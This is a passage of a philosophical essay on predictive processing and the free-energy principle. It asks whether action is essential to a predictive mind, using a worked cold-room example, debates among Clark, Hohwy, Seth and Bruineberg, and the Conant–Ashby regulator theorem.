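# Is Action Essential to a Predictive Mind?

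## Prediction, action and the question of what is essential

Predictive processing is a theory of the mind, with roots in neuroscience and philosophy, on which the brain constantly predicts the signals that will arrive from the senses, compares the predictions with what does arrive, and reduces the difference. In the 1860s the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that perception is unconscious inference. Nerves deliver only the effects of objects, so the brain has to work back from the effects to their causes. Helmholtz also regarded every voluntary movement that changes how things look as an experiment. Wiese and Metzinger quote this remark in their primer on the theory, *Vanilla PP for Philosophers* (2017).

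The brain can reduce a mismatch between prediction and signal by changing the prediction or by moving the body so that the signal changes. Someone who expects a warm room and walks into a cold one can conclude that the heating is off, and can also turn it on. Theorists call revising beliefs perceptual inference and, in one common use of the term, call acting on the world active inference. Hardly anyone doubts that animals do both, but theorists disagree about whether a mind has to act at all. Suppose a system only predicted its input, whether sounds, images or words, and became extremely good at it, but never affected what came in next. Would it lack something that a mind must have, or only something that minds happen to have? Much of the disagreement arises because theorists use the words "essential" and "action" for different things, so it helps to begin with a case small enough to calculate.

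### A cold room

A simple predictive system might have one sensor, a thermometer, and estimate one thing, the temperature of the room. It has a generative model, an internal account of how hidden causes produce its input, in which the hidden cause is the true temperature. In the model, the room is normally around 20 degrees, and the thermometer shows the true temperature give or take some noise. Each of these assumptions has a precision, the inverse of its variance, which expresses how reliable it is. The expectation of 20 has precision 1, and the thermometer has precision 3. The thermometer now reads 16.

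The prediction error, the difference between the predicted reading and the actual one, is four degrees. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, the new estimate is the average of 20 and 16 weighted by their precisions, which is (1 × 20 + 3 × 16) / 4 = 17. The room is colder than usual, though probably not quite as cold as the thermometer shows. This updating is called perceptual inference. According to the theory, a brain does it at many levels at once, and the beliefs at one level supply the expectations for the level below.

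Theorists score a belief by its variational free energy. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, work through the mathematics and arrive, for bell-shaped uncertainties like these, at a sum of squared prediction errors with precisions as weights. For the cold room, with constants dropped, it is

F = ½ [3(s − m)² + 1(m − 20)²]

where s is the reading and m is the belief. If the belief stays at 20, F is ½ × 3 × 16 = 24. If the belief moves to 17, F is ½ × (3 + 9) = 6, and no other belief gives a lower figure.

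The remaining 6 is the surprise of the reading, in the technical sense of the negative logarithm of an input's probability under the model. Under this model, readings should scatter around 20 with a variance of 4/3 (1 from the room and 1/3 from the thermometer), so the surprise of a 16 is ½ × ¾ × 4² = 6, with the same constant dropped. Free energy always equals surprise plus a penalty for the distance between the current belief and the best belief that the evidence supports, so it can never be smaller than surprise. Here the penalty was 18 before the revision and is 0 after it. Free energy is also more practical to calculate, because calculating surprise directly requires a sum over every possible cause of the input, which is often intractable.

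Further revision cannot lower the figure, because the thermometer still reads 16 and that reading is as improbable under the model as before. The figure can fall only if the reading changes, which requires something to warm the room.

| | Reading | Belief | Free energy | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 16 | 20 | 24 | 6 |
| After revision | 16 | 17 | 6 | 6 |
| Heater has raised the room to 18 | 18 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
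| Heater has raised the room to 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Action can lower surprise itself, whereas perception only tightens the bound that free energy places on it. Buckley and colleagues built a simulated agent that shows this pattern. The agent sits on a line with a heat source at one point and senses the local temperature and how fast it is changing. It starts at 20 degrees with a model that predicts 4. While it cannot move, it infers the true temperature if its sensor is far more precise than its model, but if the two are equally precise, its belief settles between 20 and 4. Once it can move, it moves away from the heat until it senses 4 degrees, and free energy falls lower than it did through inference alone.

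The agent's model is false. In the model, temperature drifts towards 4 on its own, but the world matches the model only because the agent moves. The programmers also had to build in the knowledge of how moving changes the temperature, because the aim of reducing error does not specify which movements will reduce it.

A more serious qualification is that the result that only action lowers surprise holds for a fixed model, and models can change. In *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, Bogacz (2017) sets out how a simple network can learn from its input, without acting, both the typical value of a feature and how uncertain that value is. If the room stayed at 16 degrees for a month with the heater off, such a network would come to expect 16, and the surprise of a 16 would then be 0 on the scale above. Merely cutting the thermometer's precision from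 3 to 1 would also help, because the belief would settle at 18 and surprise on that scale would fall from 6 to 4 (the dropped constant rises by about 0.2).

So the mathematics alone does not make action indispensable. Action becomes indispensable when the system has an expectation it cannot give up. A human body runs at about 37 degrees, and a person whose brain learned to expect 30 would die without being surprised. Vance, in *Action Prevents Error* (2017), discusses such a proposal, in which predictions about blood sugar cannot be revised, so the body has to act when the level falls. Vance thinks this works for blood sugar but not for most of what people do, since most goals are flexible and need constant revision.

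The word "expects" is also ambiguous in the cold room example. A weather forecaster who expected 20 degrees and reads 16 should correct the forecast, while a householder should light the stove, yet the formula is the same for both. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that the expectations in the model serve as desires, and that they are assuming these desires favour survival, an assumption probably justified by evolution.

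### How a prediction becomes a movement

In *Predictions not commands*, Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012) propose that the brain moves an arm by sending predictions down the spinal cord. (Karl Friston is the neuroscientist behind the free-energy principle, the thesis that anything that keeps itself in existence must keep its surprise low.) In their account, the signals that descend from motor cortex are predictions of proprioceptive input, the signals from muscles and joints about the body's position. On the usual account, the descending signals are commands. The brain works out which muscle commands will bring about the desired result, sends them, and keeps a copy from which it predicts what the movement will feel like.

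In Vance's example of reaching for a cup, the intention is a high-level prediction that the hand is moving to the cup. Lower levels turn it into detailed predictions of what the stretch sensors in the arm muscles would signal along the way. Motor neurons in the spinal cord compare these predictions with the sensors' actual signals. The hand has not moved yet, so the two differ, and the difference makes the motor neurons fire and the muscles contract until the signals match the predictions. The knee-jerk reflex uses the same loop. In both cases, the reflex makes the prediction come true, whereas elsewhere in the brain an error corrects the prediction. *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* (2015) describes the descending prediction as a set point for the reflex, like the target temperature of a thermostat. The prediction does not prescribe muscular forces, so *Reflections on agranular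 architecture* (2013) recommends the word "intentions" over "commands".

The account applies only to some senses. In speech, according to *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026), proprioceptive errors drive movement through reflexes, while an unexpected sound leads the speaker to revise a belief and affects the muscles only indirectly.

In the cold room, the evidence lowered the belief to 17. If the evidence that the arm is still likewise revised the prediction that the hand is moving, the arm would stay where it was. The usual answer is that the brain lowers the precision of that evidence, so that the prediction lasts long enough for the reflex to make it true. Vance finds this insufficient because people adjust their reach while reaching, which takes an accurate running estimate of where the arm is, and in this theory the pathways that would have to carry that estimate are already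 being used to predict where the arm should be.

Vance's other objections are based on patients who can still move their limbs after losing the sensory nerve fibres in them. The theory can explain why they move at all. Adams and colleagues point out that with no signal coming back, the whole prediction counts as error, and the muscles still contract. The patients' accuracy is harder to explain, because the same prediction should now produce a very different error and so a different movement. Yet one patient, reaching with eyes closed, was as accurate as healthy people when moving fast but much worse when moving slowly. Another could still drive his old car but found it impossible to learn to drive a new one. These observations come from very few people, and a defender could propose that the patients' brains had relearned which predictions to send. Vance replies that there is no evidence of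 a relearning period after the damage, and that a brain able to relearn how to drive the old car should have been able to learn to drive the new one.

I would not want to rest much on either side of this, and the present question does not require it.

In Vance's alternative, motor commands travel in their own channel, and a copy of each command produces a prediction of what the movement will feel like. The movement then prevents the error that would have arisen had the limb stayed still. If Vance is right, Adams and colleagues are wrong about the spinal cord, but acting is still a way of keeping prediction error low.

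### What "active inference" covers

Vance is also a good guide to the term itself, which has at least four uses:

- Friston and several co-authors use it for perception and action together. Adams and colleagues do the same.
- The philosopher Jakob Hohwy uses it for the action half only, in contrast to perceptual inference.
- The neuroscientist Anil Seth starts from acting to confirm predictions, and argues that the term should also cover acting to disconfirm them and acting to decide between rival hypotheses.
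- The philosopher Michael Rescorla uses it for the specific theory of motor control that runs through predictions and reflexes. Vance follows this use.

The term "active inference" has since broadened. Free energy depends on observations, so it cannot rank futures that nobody has observed yet. Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025), in *Five Fristonian Formulae*, describe a further step in which the system scores each possible course of action by its expected free energy, which favours both reaching preferred outcomes and gaining information. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (2026) includes this kind of planning in its definition of active inference.

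In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) propose experiments to test the hypothesis that what a person is conscious of never changes without active inference. They count as active inference any policy-guided control of precision anywhere in the brain, including a shift of attention with the eyes at rest. They concede that it may be impossible to eliminate all active inference in people without making them unconscious, so their experiments would compare more of it with less. They have not yet reported results.

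Whether minds need active inference depends largely on what the term means. If active inference is Rescorla's reflex theory, then the claim that minds need it fails as soon as someone thinks without using those reflexes. If it is what Robinson and colleagues mean, it is hard to say what observation could count directly against the claim. Below, the term has Hohwy's meaning, acting to change the input, except when discussing authors who use it differently.

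### Four claims about action

A passive learner is a system that learns to predict a stream of input which its own outputs do not affect during learning. The cold-room system becomes one if its owner removes the heater and trains it on a log of last winter's temperatures. A language model learning from stored text is another, since the text stays the same whatever the model predicts. People who think that such a system lacks something essential may have any of these claims in mind:

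1. Action is part of what a mind is.
2. Building a mind takes action.
3. Knowing the causes of one's input takes action.
4. Staying in existence takes action.

On the constitutive claim, action is part of what a mind is, as having three sides is part of being a triangle. A single mind that does not act would refute this claim, however that mind came about. On the causal claim, action is needed to build a mind but need not be part of it, just as scaffolding may be needed to build a house without being part of the house. An adult who loses all movement but goes on thinking counts against the constitutive claim but not the causal one, because that adult had acted for decades beforehand. Testing the causal claim would require a mind that had never acted, such as a passive learner with a mind.

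The claim about knowledge is narrower. Suppose the log shows that the room is warmer whenever the hall lamp is on. The lamp may heat the room, or someone may come home and switch on the lamp and the stove together. The log fits both explanations, but turning on the lamp oneself would tell them apart. This is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing its value. A system that could not intervene might still know a great deal about temperatures, and it might have a mind even if it were wrong about whether the lamp heats the room.

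The free-energy principle begins with the claim about existence. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, reason that every living thing has to remain within a limited set of states. A fish out of water is in a surprising state, and a fish that did not avoid such states would soon die. Wiese and Metzinger introduce the same thought with the deliberate tautology that an organism that stays alive for a certain time does not die during that time. Concluding that action is necessary takes two further premises, that the surroundings would otherwise push the organism out of its range and that the organism itself does the correcting. Machines and nurses may do much of the correcting for a patient in intensive care, and nobody infers that the patient's mind is diminished in proportion. Staying alive is also not sufficient for having a mind, unless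 bacteria have minds. Moving from the conditions of life to the conditions of mind therefore requires a separate argument.

Each claim also changes depending on whether it requires the ability to act or the exercise of that ability. A person lying still and thinking about tomorrow can still act but is hardly doing so. Such a person clearly has a mind, so the sensible version of the claim requires only the ability. But suppose there are two cold-room systems, one with a working heater that happens to be off and one with no heater. Both read 16 and arrive at 17 by the same calculation, so it is unclear why an idle heater should make the difference between having a mind and lacking one. The best reply is probably that a system able to act also predicts what would happen if it did, so the calculations differ after all. But then the predictions matter, and it is a further question whether a system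 could acquire them without ever having had a heater.

Finally, "action" can mean many things. Pezzulo and colleagues call it "a suitcase word", covering everything from automatic regulation of body temperature to a trip to one's favourite ice cream shop. Wiese and Metzinger take an example from Seth. When blood sugar falls, a person can go and find something sweet, which is bodily action. The nervous system can also make the body burn its fat stores, which is autonomic action and requires no movement or decision. According to the theory, autonomic action works much as reaching does. The brain predicts a normal internal state, and an autonomic reflex brings it about instead of a muscular one.

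Covert action is a change that a system makes to its own processing without moving its body, such as a shift of attention. In the cold room, lowering the thermometer's precision would be a covert action. Some would refuse to call it action because it changes the belief but leaves the room at 16.

Total paralysis stops bodily movement, but the regulation of heart and glands continues and attention may still shift. A person who thinks while totally paralysed is therefore evidence that a mind can do without bodily movement, at least for a time. The same person is evidence that a mind can do without action altogether only if these autonomic and covert processes have also stopped, or if they should not count as action.

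## Why predictive-processing theorists disagree about action

Nearly all predictive-processing theorists include action in the theory, but they disagree about what prediction is for. If the brain predicts in order to find out what is going on around it, action is a way of getting better evidence, and a system that never acts merely has worse evidence. If the brain predicts in order to keep the body in working order, perception exists to support action, and a system that only perceives lacks the action its perception is meant to support.

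### Can a definition settle it?

Wiese and Metzinger wrote their primer for a collection whose contributors did not agree with one another, so they listed what most of them would accept. They regard seven features as necessary to predictive processing in the collection's sense of the term:

1. Top-down processing: signals from higher levels of the brain shape what happens at lower ones.
2. Statistical estimation: the brain estimates uncertain quantities.
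3. Hierarchical processing: different levels track features at different scales of space and time.
4. Prediction: estimates at one level help to predict estimates at another.
5. Prediction error minimization: the brain reduces errors, weighted by their precision.
6. Bayesian inference: over the long run the results approximate Bayes' rule.
7. Predictive control: the organism can act so that its input fits its predictions, which lets it regulate things like blood sugar and blood oxygen.

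A more elaborate version of the cold-room system, with several levels and no heater, could have the first six features on the list. It would lack only predictive control. Two experts put action on the list, but that alone doesn't show that action is essential to a predictive mind.

Wiese and Metzinger warn that the features do not amount to individually necessary and jointly sufficient conditions, and that we currently have only "a semantic cluster". This warning is hard to reconcile with calling the features "necessary". The seven features probably only specify how one group of authors will use the phrase "predictive processing". A stricter definition would not help much. If predictive processing includes control by definition, a passive learner is not a predictive-processing system, but it may still have a kind of mind that the theory leaves out.

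Some theorists also use the term more narrowly. *The Problems with Prediction*, a paper in the same collection, ranks positions by how much they try to explain. On the most modest, predictive processing covers only some perceptual processes, perhaps only vision. Broader positions add some motor processes, then everything the brain does, and finally all adaptive behaviour in living things. The modest position is coherent and needs no account of action. It is rare among philosophers because most of them took up the theory for its promise to explain perception and action by one mechanism. A vision scientist who is not looking for such a mechanism can hold the modest position without giving anything up.

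Theorists put control on the list for different reasons, depending on what they think the brain is doing, and those reasons matter more than its inclusion.

### Three readings of the same mathematics

In *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg distinguishes Helmholtzian, cybernetic and enactive interpretations of the free-energy principle.

On the Helmholtzian reading, which has been attributed to Hohwy and to Clark's earlier work, the brain resembles a scientist. It uses both perception and action to uncover the hidden causes of its sensory input, through something like hypothesis-testing. Acting amounts to running an experiment, and Hohwy adds that experiments can distinguish causal structures that observation alone cannot.

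Bruineberg's objection uses the example of a hot shower. Someone standing under scalding water has excellent evidence that the water is too hot, and any further experiment will confirm it. A brain that only sought the truth would accept that hypothesis and stay put, but people turn the tap. Bruineberg says that if the brain is a scientist, it is a "crooked scientist", committed in advance to the theory that it is alive and well and ready to tamper with the world until the evidence fits. By this standard, lighting the stove in the cold room would count as tampering, while revising the estimate to 17 was honest science.

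The example is good evidence that brains do more than find out the truth, but weaker evidence about what a mind needs. A creature that only worked out what was happening to it would soon come to harm, but it would still know that the water was too hot, and knowing that seems like something a mind does.

The cybernetic reading comes from Seth, who draws on W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer in the study of control systems. Its model is the Watt governor, which uses a pair of spinning balls to open and close a steam engine's valve and so keep its speed steady. An organism likewise has to keep essential variables steady, such as temperature and blood sugar. Seth therefore thinks predictive processing may apply more naturally to the inner senses than to sight or hearing. As Wiese and Metzinger quote him, an unexpected level of blood oxygen is probably bad news, whereas an unexpected sight may be welcome.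 On this reading, action is the purpose of the whole system, and perception is useful because it improves control. A passive learner has nothing to keep steady, so its predictions serve no purpose.

Bruineberg thinks this view explains the shower example but is too narrow to explain what people do. His need for food does not determine how he will finish a sentence, and he sometimes skips dinner to finish a paper.

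Bruineberg's enactive reading borrows from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty and the psychologist James Gibson. Gibson's term "affordance" means a possibility for action that the environment offers an animal. A skilled footballer sees a gap between two defenders as something to run into, without first calculating what to do about it. If the other side has a corner kick, the gap looks instead like a chance to counter-attack later. Merleau-Ponty observed that a painting has a best distance for viewing, and that people drift towards it without deciding to. Bruineberg takes such cases to show that skilled agents constantly tend towards a better grip on their situation. On this reading, the generative model represents the agent acting in its surroundings, including its habits and customs.

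This reading is the most demanding for a passive learner, because the learner would be modelling something different from what an agent models, rather than modelling the same thing less well. But the reading relies heavily on experiences of skilled engagement, such as a footballer's, which suit it well. People also listen to rain and look at stars, and it takes more argument to show that they see the stars in terms of things to do.

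### Clark, Hohwy and Seth in conversation

The philosopher Andy Clark came to give action a larger role in his account. He explains the change in "Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing", a blog post accompanying his book *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016). The conservative view is that prediction error represents what the brain has not yet explained, and that a good model mirrors the causal structure of the world. Clark prefers to describe prediction error as sensory information the organism has not yet used to guide what it does. He gives the example of gannets, diving seabirds that fold their wings just before they hit the water, timing this by how fast the image of the surface expands. The cue is easy to compute, requires no detailed model of the sea, and is available only to a bird in motion. Clark thinks that even in the rare cases of "pure" perception, the way a creature divides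 up the world still reflects its needs for action.

He also calls the change partly cosmetic, since the mathematics and algorithms stay the same. If both descriptions fit the same equations, we cannot use them to show that action is more fundamental, and the argument has to depend on which models brains build.

Hohwy replied in the comments, signing himself "Staunch Internalist". He argued that a system that minimizes prediction error approximates Bayesian inference in the long run, so anyone who gives up talk of inference also gives up predictive processing. Bringing in action doesn't change this, he said, because action also minimizes prediction error and is "just as inferential as perception". In his view, the brain uses whichever of the two reduces error best over time. If that is right, a system with only perception would have fewer ways to reduce error, but nothing in this argument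 makes action essential.

Yet Hohwy has another argument in which action looks less optional. In a passage from his 2013 book that Bruineberg quotes, he asks why anyone should minimize prediction error. He cannot answer that it leads to true beliefs, because he is trying to explain what truth and error amount to for a brain. He answers that someone who failed to do it would fail to protect themselves from disorder. Bruineberg replies that a Helmholtzian who justifies minimizing prediction error by appeal to survival must accept that it favours whatever keeps the organism in good condition over whatever is accurate.

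In the same comment thread, Seth distinguished whether a system's predictions concern what matters to the organism from whether the system explicitly computes prediction errors, two questions the others had conflated. A steam governor, for example, serves a purpose without computing prediction errors. Seth still kept inference in his account, partly because of a theorem that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates, and partly because an explicit model can predict how possible actions would change what the senses register, which can guide the organism back to a healthy state. He hoped models and experiments would show this practical benefit.

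Clark later extended the argument to consciousness as a co-author of *Expecting some Action* (Nave, Deane and colleagues, 2022). The paper proposes that perceptual experience consists in knowing what one is in a position to do. It discusses a patient known as DF, whose brain damage left her unaware of the size and shape of a slot in front of her. She can easily post a letter through the slot when asked, but she cannot show its width with her hands, turn the letter to match it without posting, or post the letter unprompted. So guiding a movement does not require normal visual experience, and the paper concludes that experience goes with being aware of a range of possible actions. The case also fits a simpler explanation, that DF lost some of her sight and therefore some of her options. On the paper's account, experience depends on how a person implicitly takes herself to be poised to act.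 She could be wrong about that, which will matter for the discussion of paralysis.

### The survival argument

Bruineberg adds a step to the earlier argument that organisms must act to exist. An animal's nervous system has no direct access to the range of states in which the animal can live, so it has to estimate that range. If the estimate is good, the animal can stay alive by expecting to be in those healthy states and minimizing free energy relative to that expectation. But as in the cold room, revising beliefs is not enough, and a cold lizard has to move to a sunny rock.

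Taken as a claim about persistence in general, this is false. A pebble does nothing and lasts far longer than a lizard. It does not need to correct its states, because ordinary disturbances do not threaten them. According to Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, defenders of the principle have described pebbles, steam governors and swinging pendulums as minimizing free energy. When two pendulums hang from one beam, each affects the other by moving the beam, until they swing in step. One can describe each as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference, since neither pendulum can do anything to change its situation. They reserve "adaptive" active inference for systems that compare possible courses of action and select the one with the lowest expected free energy.

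A system can also act in ways that help it persist without predicting anything. Clark has a wind-up toy car in his office that avoids falling off tables. When its front wheels go over the edge, the body drops, a sideways wheel touches the surface, and the same clockwork drives the car back to safety. The car has no sensors in the usual sense and calculates nothing. Clark accepts that it minimizes free energy but denies that it predicts.

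The argument therefore depends on the premise that an organism, unlike a pebble, would leave its range if it did not correct itself. Even with that premise, the conclusion is only about organisms, not minds. A brain needs oxygen, but nobody infers that oxygen is part of thought. Likewise, even if no animal would have a mind unless it acted, it does not follow that acting is part of having a mind, because acting might only be a cause.

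Theorists usually close the gap by holding that life and mind are continuous, so that thinking is a developed form of staying alive. Kiverstein and colleagues start from that assumption. In the discussion under Clark's post, Kiverstein defended it by saying that bacteria and humans both cope skilfully with what their surroundings offer, and differ in how many skills they have. Clark agreed that some coping needs no prediction, but thought that whether all coping could work that way was an empirical question. He suspected that single-celled organisms respond to a world without knowing one. The survival argument cannot settle this disagreement, because it has to assume that life and mind are continuous.

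### The meaning argument

Kiverstein and colleagues offer a related but better argument, which starts from an old problem in artificial intelligence. An artificial agent may store a great deal of knowledge, any piece of which might bear on the present situation, and it has to find the relevant pieces without searching through all of them. Organisms seem to do this easily. The enactive explanation is that organisms have needs. A sensor's state may correlate with the weather, but the correlation means nothing to the system containing the sensor unless the weather can be good or bad for that system.

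They name two conditions for things to go well or badly for a system from its own point of view. One is autonomy, which means that the processes that make up the system sustain one another and the whole would collapse if they stopped. The other is adaptivity, the ability to detect a drift towards danger and reverse it in time. A bacterium that swims towards food and away from toxins has both. They also think that habits could play the role of metabolism. Smoking a cigarette every morning is a pattern that sustains itself through repetition and would fade if the smoker stopped. It creates a standard by which situations are better or worse, even though it harms the body. A robot with self-sustaining habits might therefore have something at stake without being alive.

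The pebble example doesn't refute this argument, because a pebble has nothing at stake. The argument also doesn't obviously confuse causes with constituents, because it concerns what makes a state meaningful. The difficulty is showing that having something at stake requires action. If a person is trapped under a fallen beam while floodwater rises, the water matters to her because she can drown, even though she can do nothing about it. It would matter just as much if she had never been able to escape. For the water to matter to her, she needs something to lose and some grasp of losing it.

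An enactivist would answer that she has something to lose only because her body is maintaining itself at that moment. That is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion, that a mind must belong to something that keeps itself going. Metabolism might be enough for that, without any need to move, look around or choose. A theorist who wants the stronger conclusion has to insist on adaptivity, and must also explain why detecting danger is not enough without the power to avert it.

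Kiverstein and colleagues also say that a living system's history helps to make its states meaningful. This makes causal and constitutive dependence harder to tell apart, because a thing's history can be part of what it is. A banknote, for example, is genuine only if the right authority printed it, so even a perfect copy is a forgery. If meaning works the same way, past action could be constitutive of a mind that no longer acts. Someone who lost all movement in middle age would keep the meanings she had acquired, while a passive learner who had never acted would have none. But then two systems could be identical in every present respect, including what they would do next, and differ in whether anything meant something to them. Many people will find that hard to accept for thoughts, even though it seems natural for banknotes.

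### Things with no active states

Friston's own work suggests that the free-energy principle does not require action. Nave and colleagues quote him describing the principle as a theory of every "thing" that one can distinguish statistically from other things. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2023), Friston and several co-authors sort such things by how they exchange influences with their surroundings.

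Friston and his co-authors divide states into external states, which lie outside a thing; internal states, which lie inside it; sensory states, which carry influence inwards; and active states, which carry it outwards. They call a thing inert if it has no active states and active if it has some. An active thing is "strange" if its active states don't directly influence its internal states. A strange thing can register what it does only through the effects on its senses, so it can be described as inferring its own actions in the same way as it infers the rest of the world. They suggest that this gives it apparent agency, and that strange things may be the right kind for describing sentient behaviour.

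The cold-room system illustrates the difference. Without a heater it is roughly inert, because the thermometer responds to the room but the system does not affect the room. With a heater and a wire that sends the heater's state directly to the part that does the estimating, the system is active but not strange. Without that wire, it has to infer from the temperature whether its heater is on, which makes it strange.

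The free-energy principle applies to inert things, and for some of them it makes sense to speak of internal states that track what lies outside. The principle therefore does not show that every system must act. A passive learner, considered only in relation to the data it learns from, seems to be inert in this sense. Action has been linked to the further notion of sentience, but only as a suggestion. The example of the cold-room heater with its wire cut shows why this suggestion should not be read as giving a sufficient condition, since nobody would suppose that cutting the wire had made the room's thermostat sentient. Having active states is also undemanding, since a pendulum nudging its beam has them.

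Theorists dispute whether the mathematics of the free-energy principle can capture action in the enactive sense. Kiverstein and colleagues report an argument by Aguilera and colleagues that the principle's assumptions hold only where a system and its surroundings influence each other symmetrically. On the enactive view, the relation is asymmetric, because an agent adjusts the exchange to suit itself. If Aguilera and colleagues are right, the principle would describe simple physical systems such as pendulums better than it describes animals, and it would be a poor basis for proving that minds must act. Kiverstein and colleagues think it is too soon to give up on combining the principle with enactivism.

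### Acting without active inference

Even theorists who agree that minds must act have to explain what makes a system act when it could revise its prediction instead. Vance calls this the action/revision problem. When someone is about to reach for a cup, the system could remove the prediction error by moving the hand or by giving up the prediction that the hand is moving. The same part of the system can't usefully do both at once, because the brain would stop predicting the movement just as the hand began it.

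Hohwy proposes that the predictions that lead to action are counterfactual, meaning they are about what the sensory input would be if the person moved. Vance replies that a conditional such as "If I raised my arm, I would feel such-and-such" can be true while the arm is at rest. Raising the arm does not make it true, so the prediction creates no error for movement to remove. The false, unconditional prediction that the arm is up could drive the movement. But false predictions also occur in vision and hearing, where the brain normally corrects them.

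The more popular answer, described earlier, is that the brain reduces the precision of the evidence that the arm is still. Vance also objects that the same pathways would have to alternate, several times within one reach, between predicting the desired position and predicting the actual one. Vance does not see how the system could retain its goal while predicting the actual position.

Clark denies that the organism must separately decide whether to act or revise its prediction. Training has taught it what kind of remedy each error calls for in its context, such as more sugar for an error about blood sugar. Markos Valaris, commenting on the post, asked why a bobsledder does not simply predict that she will crash, and then crash. Clark answered that she is reducing error relative to a high-level prediction that she avoids the crash and wins. This seems right as a description, but one can still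 ask why she does not revise the prediction that she will win.

Vance proposes instead that a controller sends motor commands through a separate channel. His account keeps the principle that minds minimize prediction error but drops the idea that predictions move the body, so acting no longer competes with revising predictions. Vance adds that his account suits exploration because it is about preventing future errors, and people who climb mountains or go to parties full of strangers accept surprises now to have fewer later.

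Vance also thinks his view explains why patients who have lost the sensory fibres in a limb can't feel where it is, even while they watch it move. If predictions about the limb's position moved it, those predictions would still be there, and the patients should still feel something. On Vance's view, the predictions stop because there is no signal left to predict. That claim needs support, because these patients still issue motor commands, and copies of those commands would ordinarily produce predictions.

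The dispute affects how much more a passive learner would need in order to act. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum describe a simulation that Friston and colleagues published in 2009. The simulated agent first observed a correct sequence of events without being able to intervene. Once the programmers let it act, it tried to make its observations match what it had learned. If brains work like this, a passive learner needs little more than suitable reflexes to become an agent. If Vance is right, it would also need a controller that encodes which commands produce which results, and its training would not have supplied one.

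### The dark room and the need for desires

Critics have argued for years that if a brain only minimizes surprise, its owner should find a dark, silent room and stay there. *The Problems with Prediction* separates three complaints within this objection. The first and simplest is that minimizing surprise seems to mean minimizing stimulation. The standard answer is that surprise depends on the creature's model, so a creature that expects regular meals will find a dark room more surprising the longer it stays. The second complaint is that the theory cannot account for play and curiosity. The third is a worry that the standard answer is too easy. If a theorist can explain any behaviour by adding an expectation of it, the theory no longer rules anything out.

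The dark-room objection applies only to theories on which reducing prediction error drives behaviour, because a passive learner cannot go and sit in a dark room. In that sense, predictive processing has difficulty explaining what motivates action.

Junker and colleagues think that theorists have given two incompatible answers to it. In the "optimistic" version, the agent has stubborn expectations of a full stomach and a warm body, and acts to make them true. The cold room example worked this way, with 20 degrees as both forecast and target. The philosopher Colin Klein objects that the prediction "when thirsty, I drink water" must resist revision, or the agent would just learn from being thirsty that it goes without water. But an agent that learns its water is contaminated ought to revise the prediction at once. One could write exceptions into the prediction, but the list would be endless.

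In the "preference" version, the system stores its preferences separately from its beliefs, so it can believe that the room is at 16 degrees and prefer 20. For each course of action it calculates an expected free energy, the sum of ambiguity (roughly, how much uncertainty would remain) and risk (how far the expected outcomes fall from the preferred ones). Suppose the preferred readings centre on 20, and the expected readings centre on 20 with the stove lit and 16 without it, all with a variance of 1. Risk is then half the squared distance between the centres, which is 0 with the stove and 8 without. Ambiguity is the same either way because the thermometer is the same. The system therefore lights the stove, without ever having to believe that the room is warm.

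Friston and colleagues tend to describe these preferences as another kind of prior belief. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in this mathematics means only a probability distribution, and that what matters is the role the distribution plays. In their example, an agent sees only blue and learns to expect blue, but still prefers red. A state that guides choice and does not change to fit the evidence is what most philosophers call a desire.

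They also examine an attempt to have the agent learn its preferences by ordinary Bayesian updating, from how often it observes each outcome. An agent that ordered spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes would conclude that it likes spaghetti and eat it forever. In the original simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal came to prefer obstacles. So a theorist who treats everything as prediction can explain less than one who admits desires. Junker and colleagues prefer the second option, and Klein's contaminated-water example seems to me a strong reason to agree.

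This matters for a system that learns by prediction alone, because it cannot tell from how often events occur which of them are worth wanting. Bruineberg makes a similar point about the optimistic version. An agent that learned the statistics of its actual surroundings would not acquire the expectations it needs, which have to describe a better world than the one it is in. The agent in the 2009 simulation avoided this problem by watching a world that its programmers had arranged to be ideal, and it acquired its goals before it could act on them. Friston has suggested that parents and teachers do something similar for children. A programmer could also install preferences in a system that has no means of pursuing them, and it would have something like desires without ever having acted.

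## Whether internal models exist for the sake of control

Seth cites a 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is a system whose outputs keep some variable within a desired range, as a thermostat and its heater do for the temperature of a room. One could infer from the theorem that models exist for the sake of control, and that a passive learner has a model but not the task it is for. Whether this inference is sound depends on what the theorem and its successors prove.

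### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system whose states occur with fixed probabilities and a regulator that responds to each state with some action. State and action together determine an outcome. The regulator is successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

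where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is 0 if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the probabilities spread over more outcomes.

Suppose a householder wants to keep a room at a steady temperature in three equally likely kinds of weather, and can light the stove, draw the blinds or do nothing. The table gives the resulting temperature in degrees.

| | Frosty | Overcast | Sunny |
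|---|---|---|---|
| Light the stove | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Do nothing | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Draw the blinds | 15 | 20 | 20 |

Suppose a householder gets the room to 20 degrees on overcast and sunny days, but on frosty days, which are one day in three, tosses a coin to decide whether to light the stove. The room is then at 20 degrees on five days in six and at 15 on the rest, so the entropy of its temperature is 0.65 bits. Lighting the stove on three frosty days in four lowers the entropy to 0.41 bits, and lighting it on every frosty day lowers it to 0.

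The proof generalizes this. If a regulator sometimes gets different outcomes in the same state, it can lower the entropy by shifting probability towards whichever of them is more common overall. An optimal regulator must therefore get a single outcome in each state.

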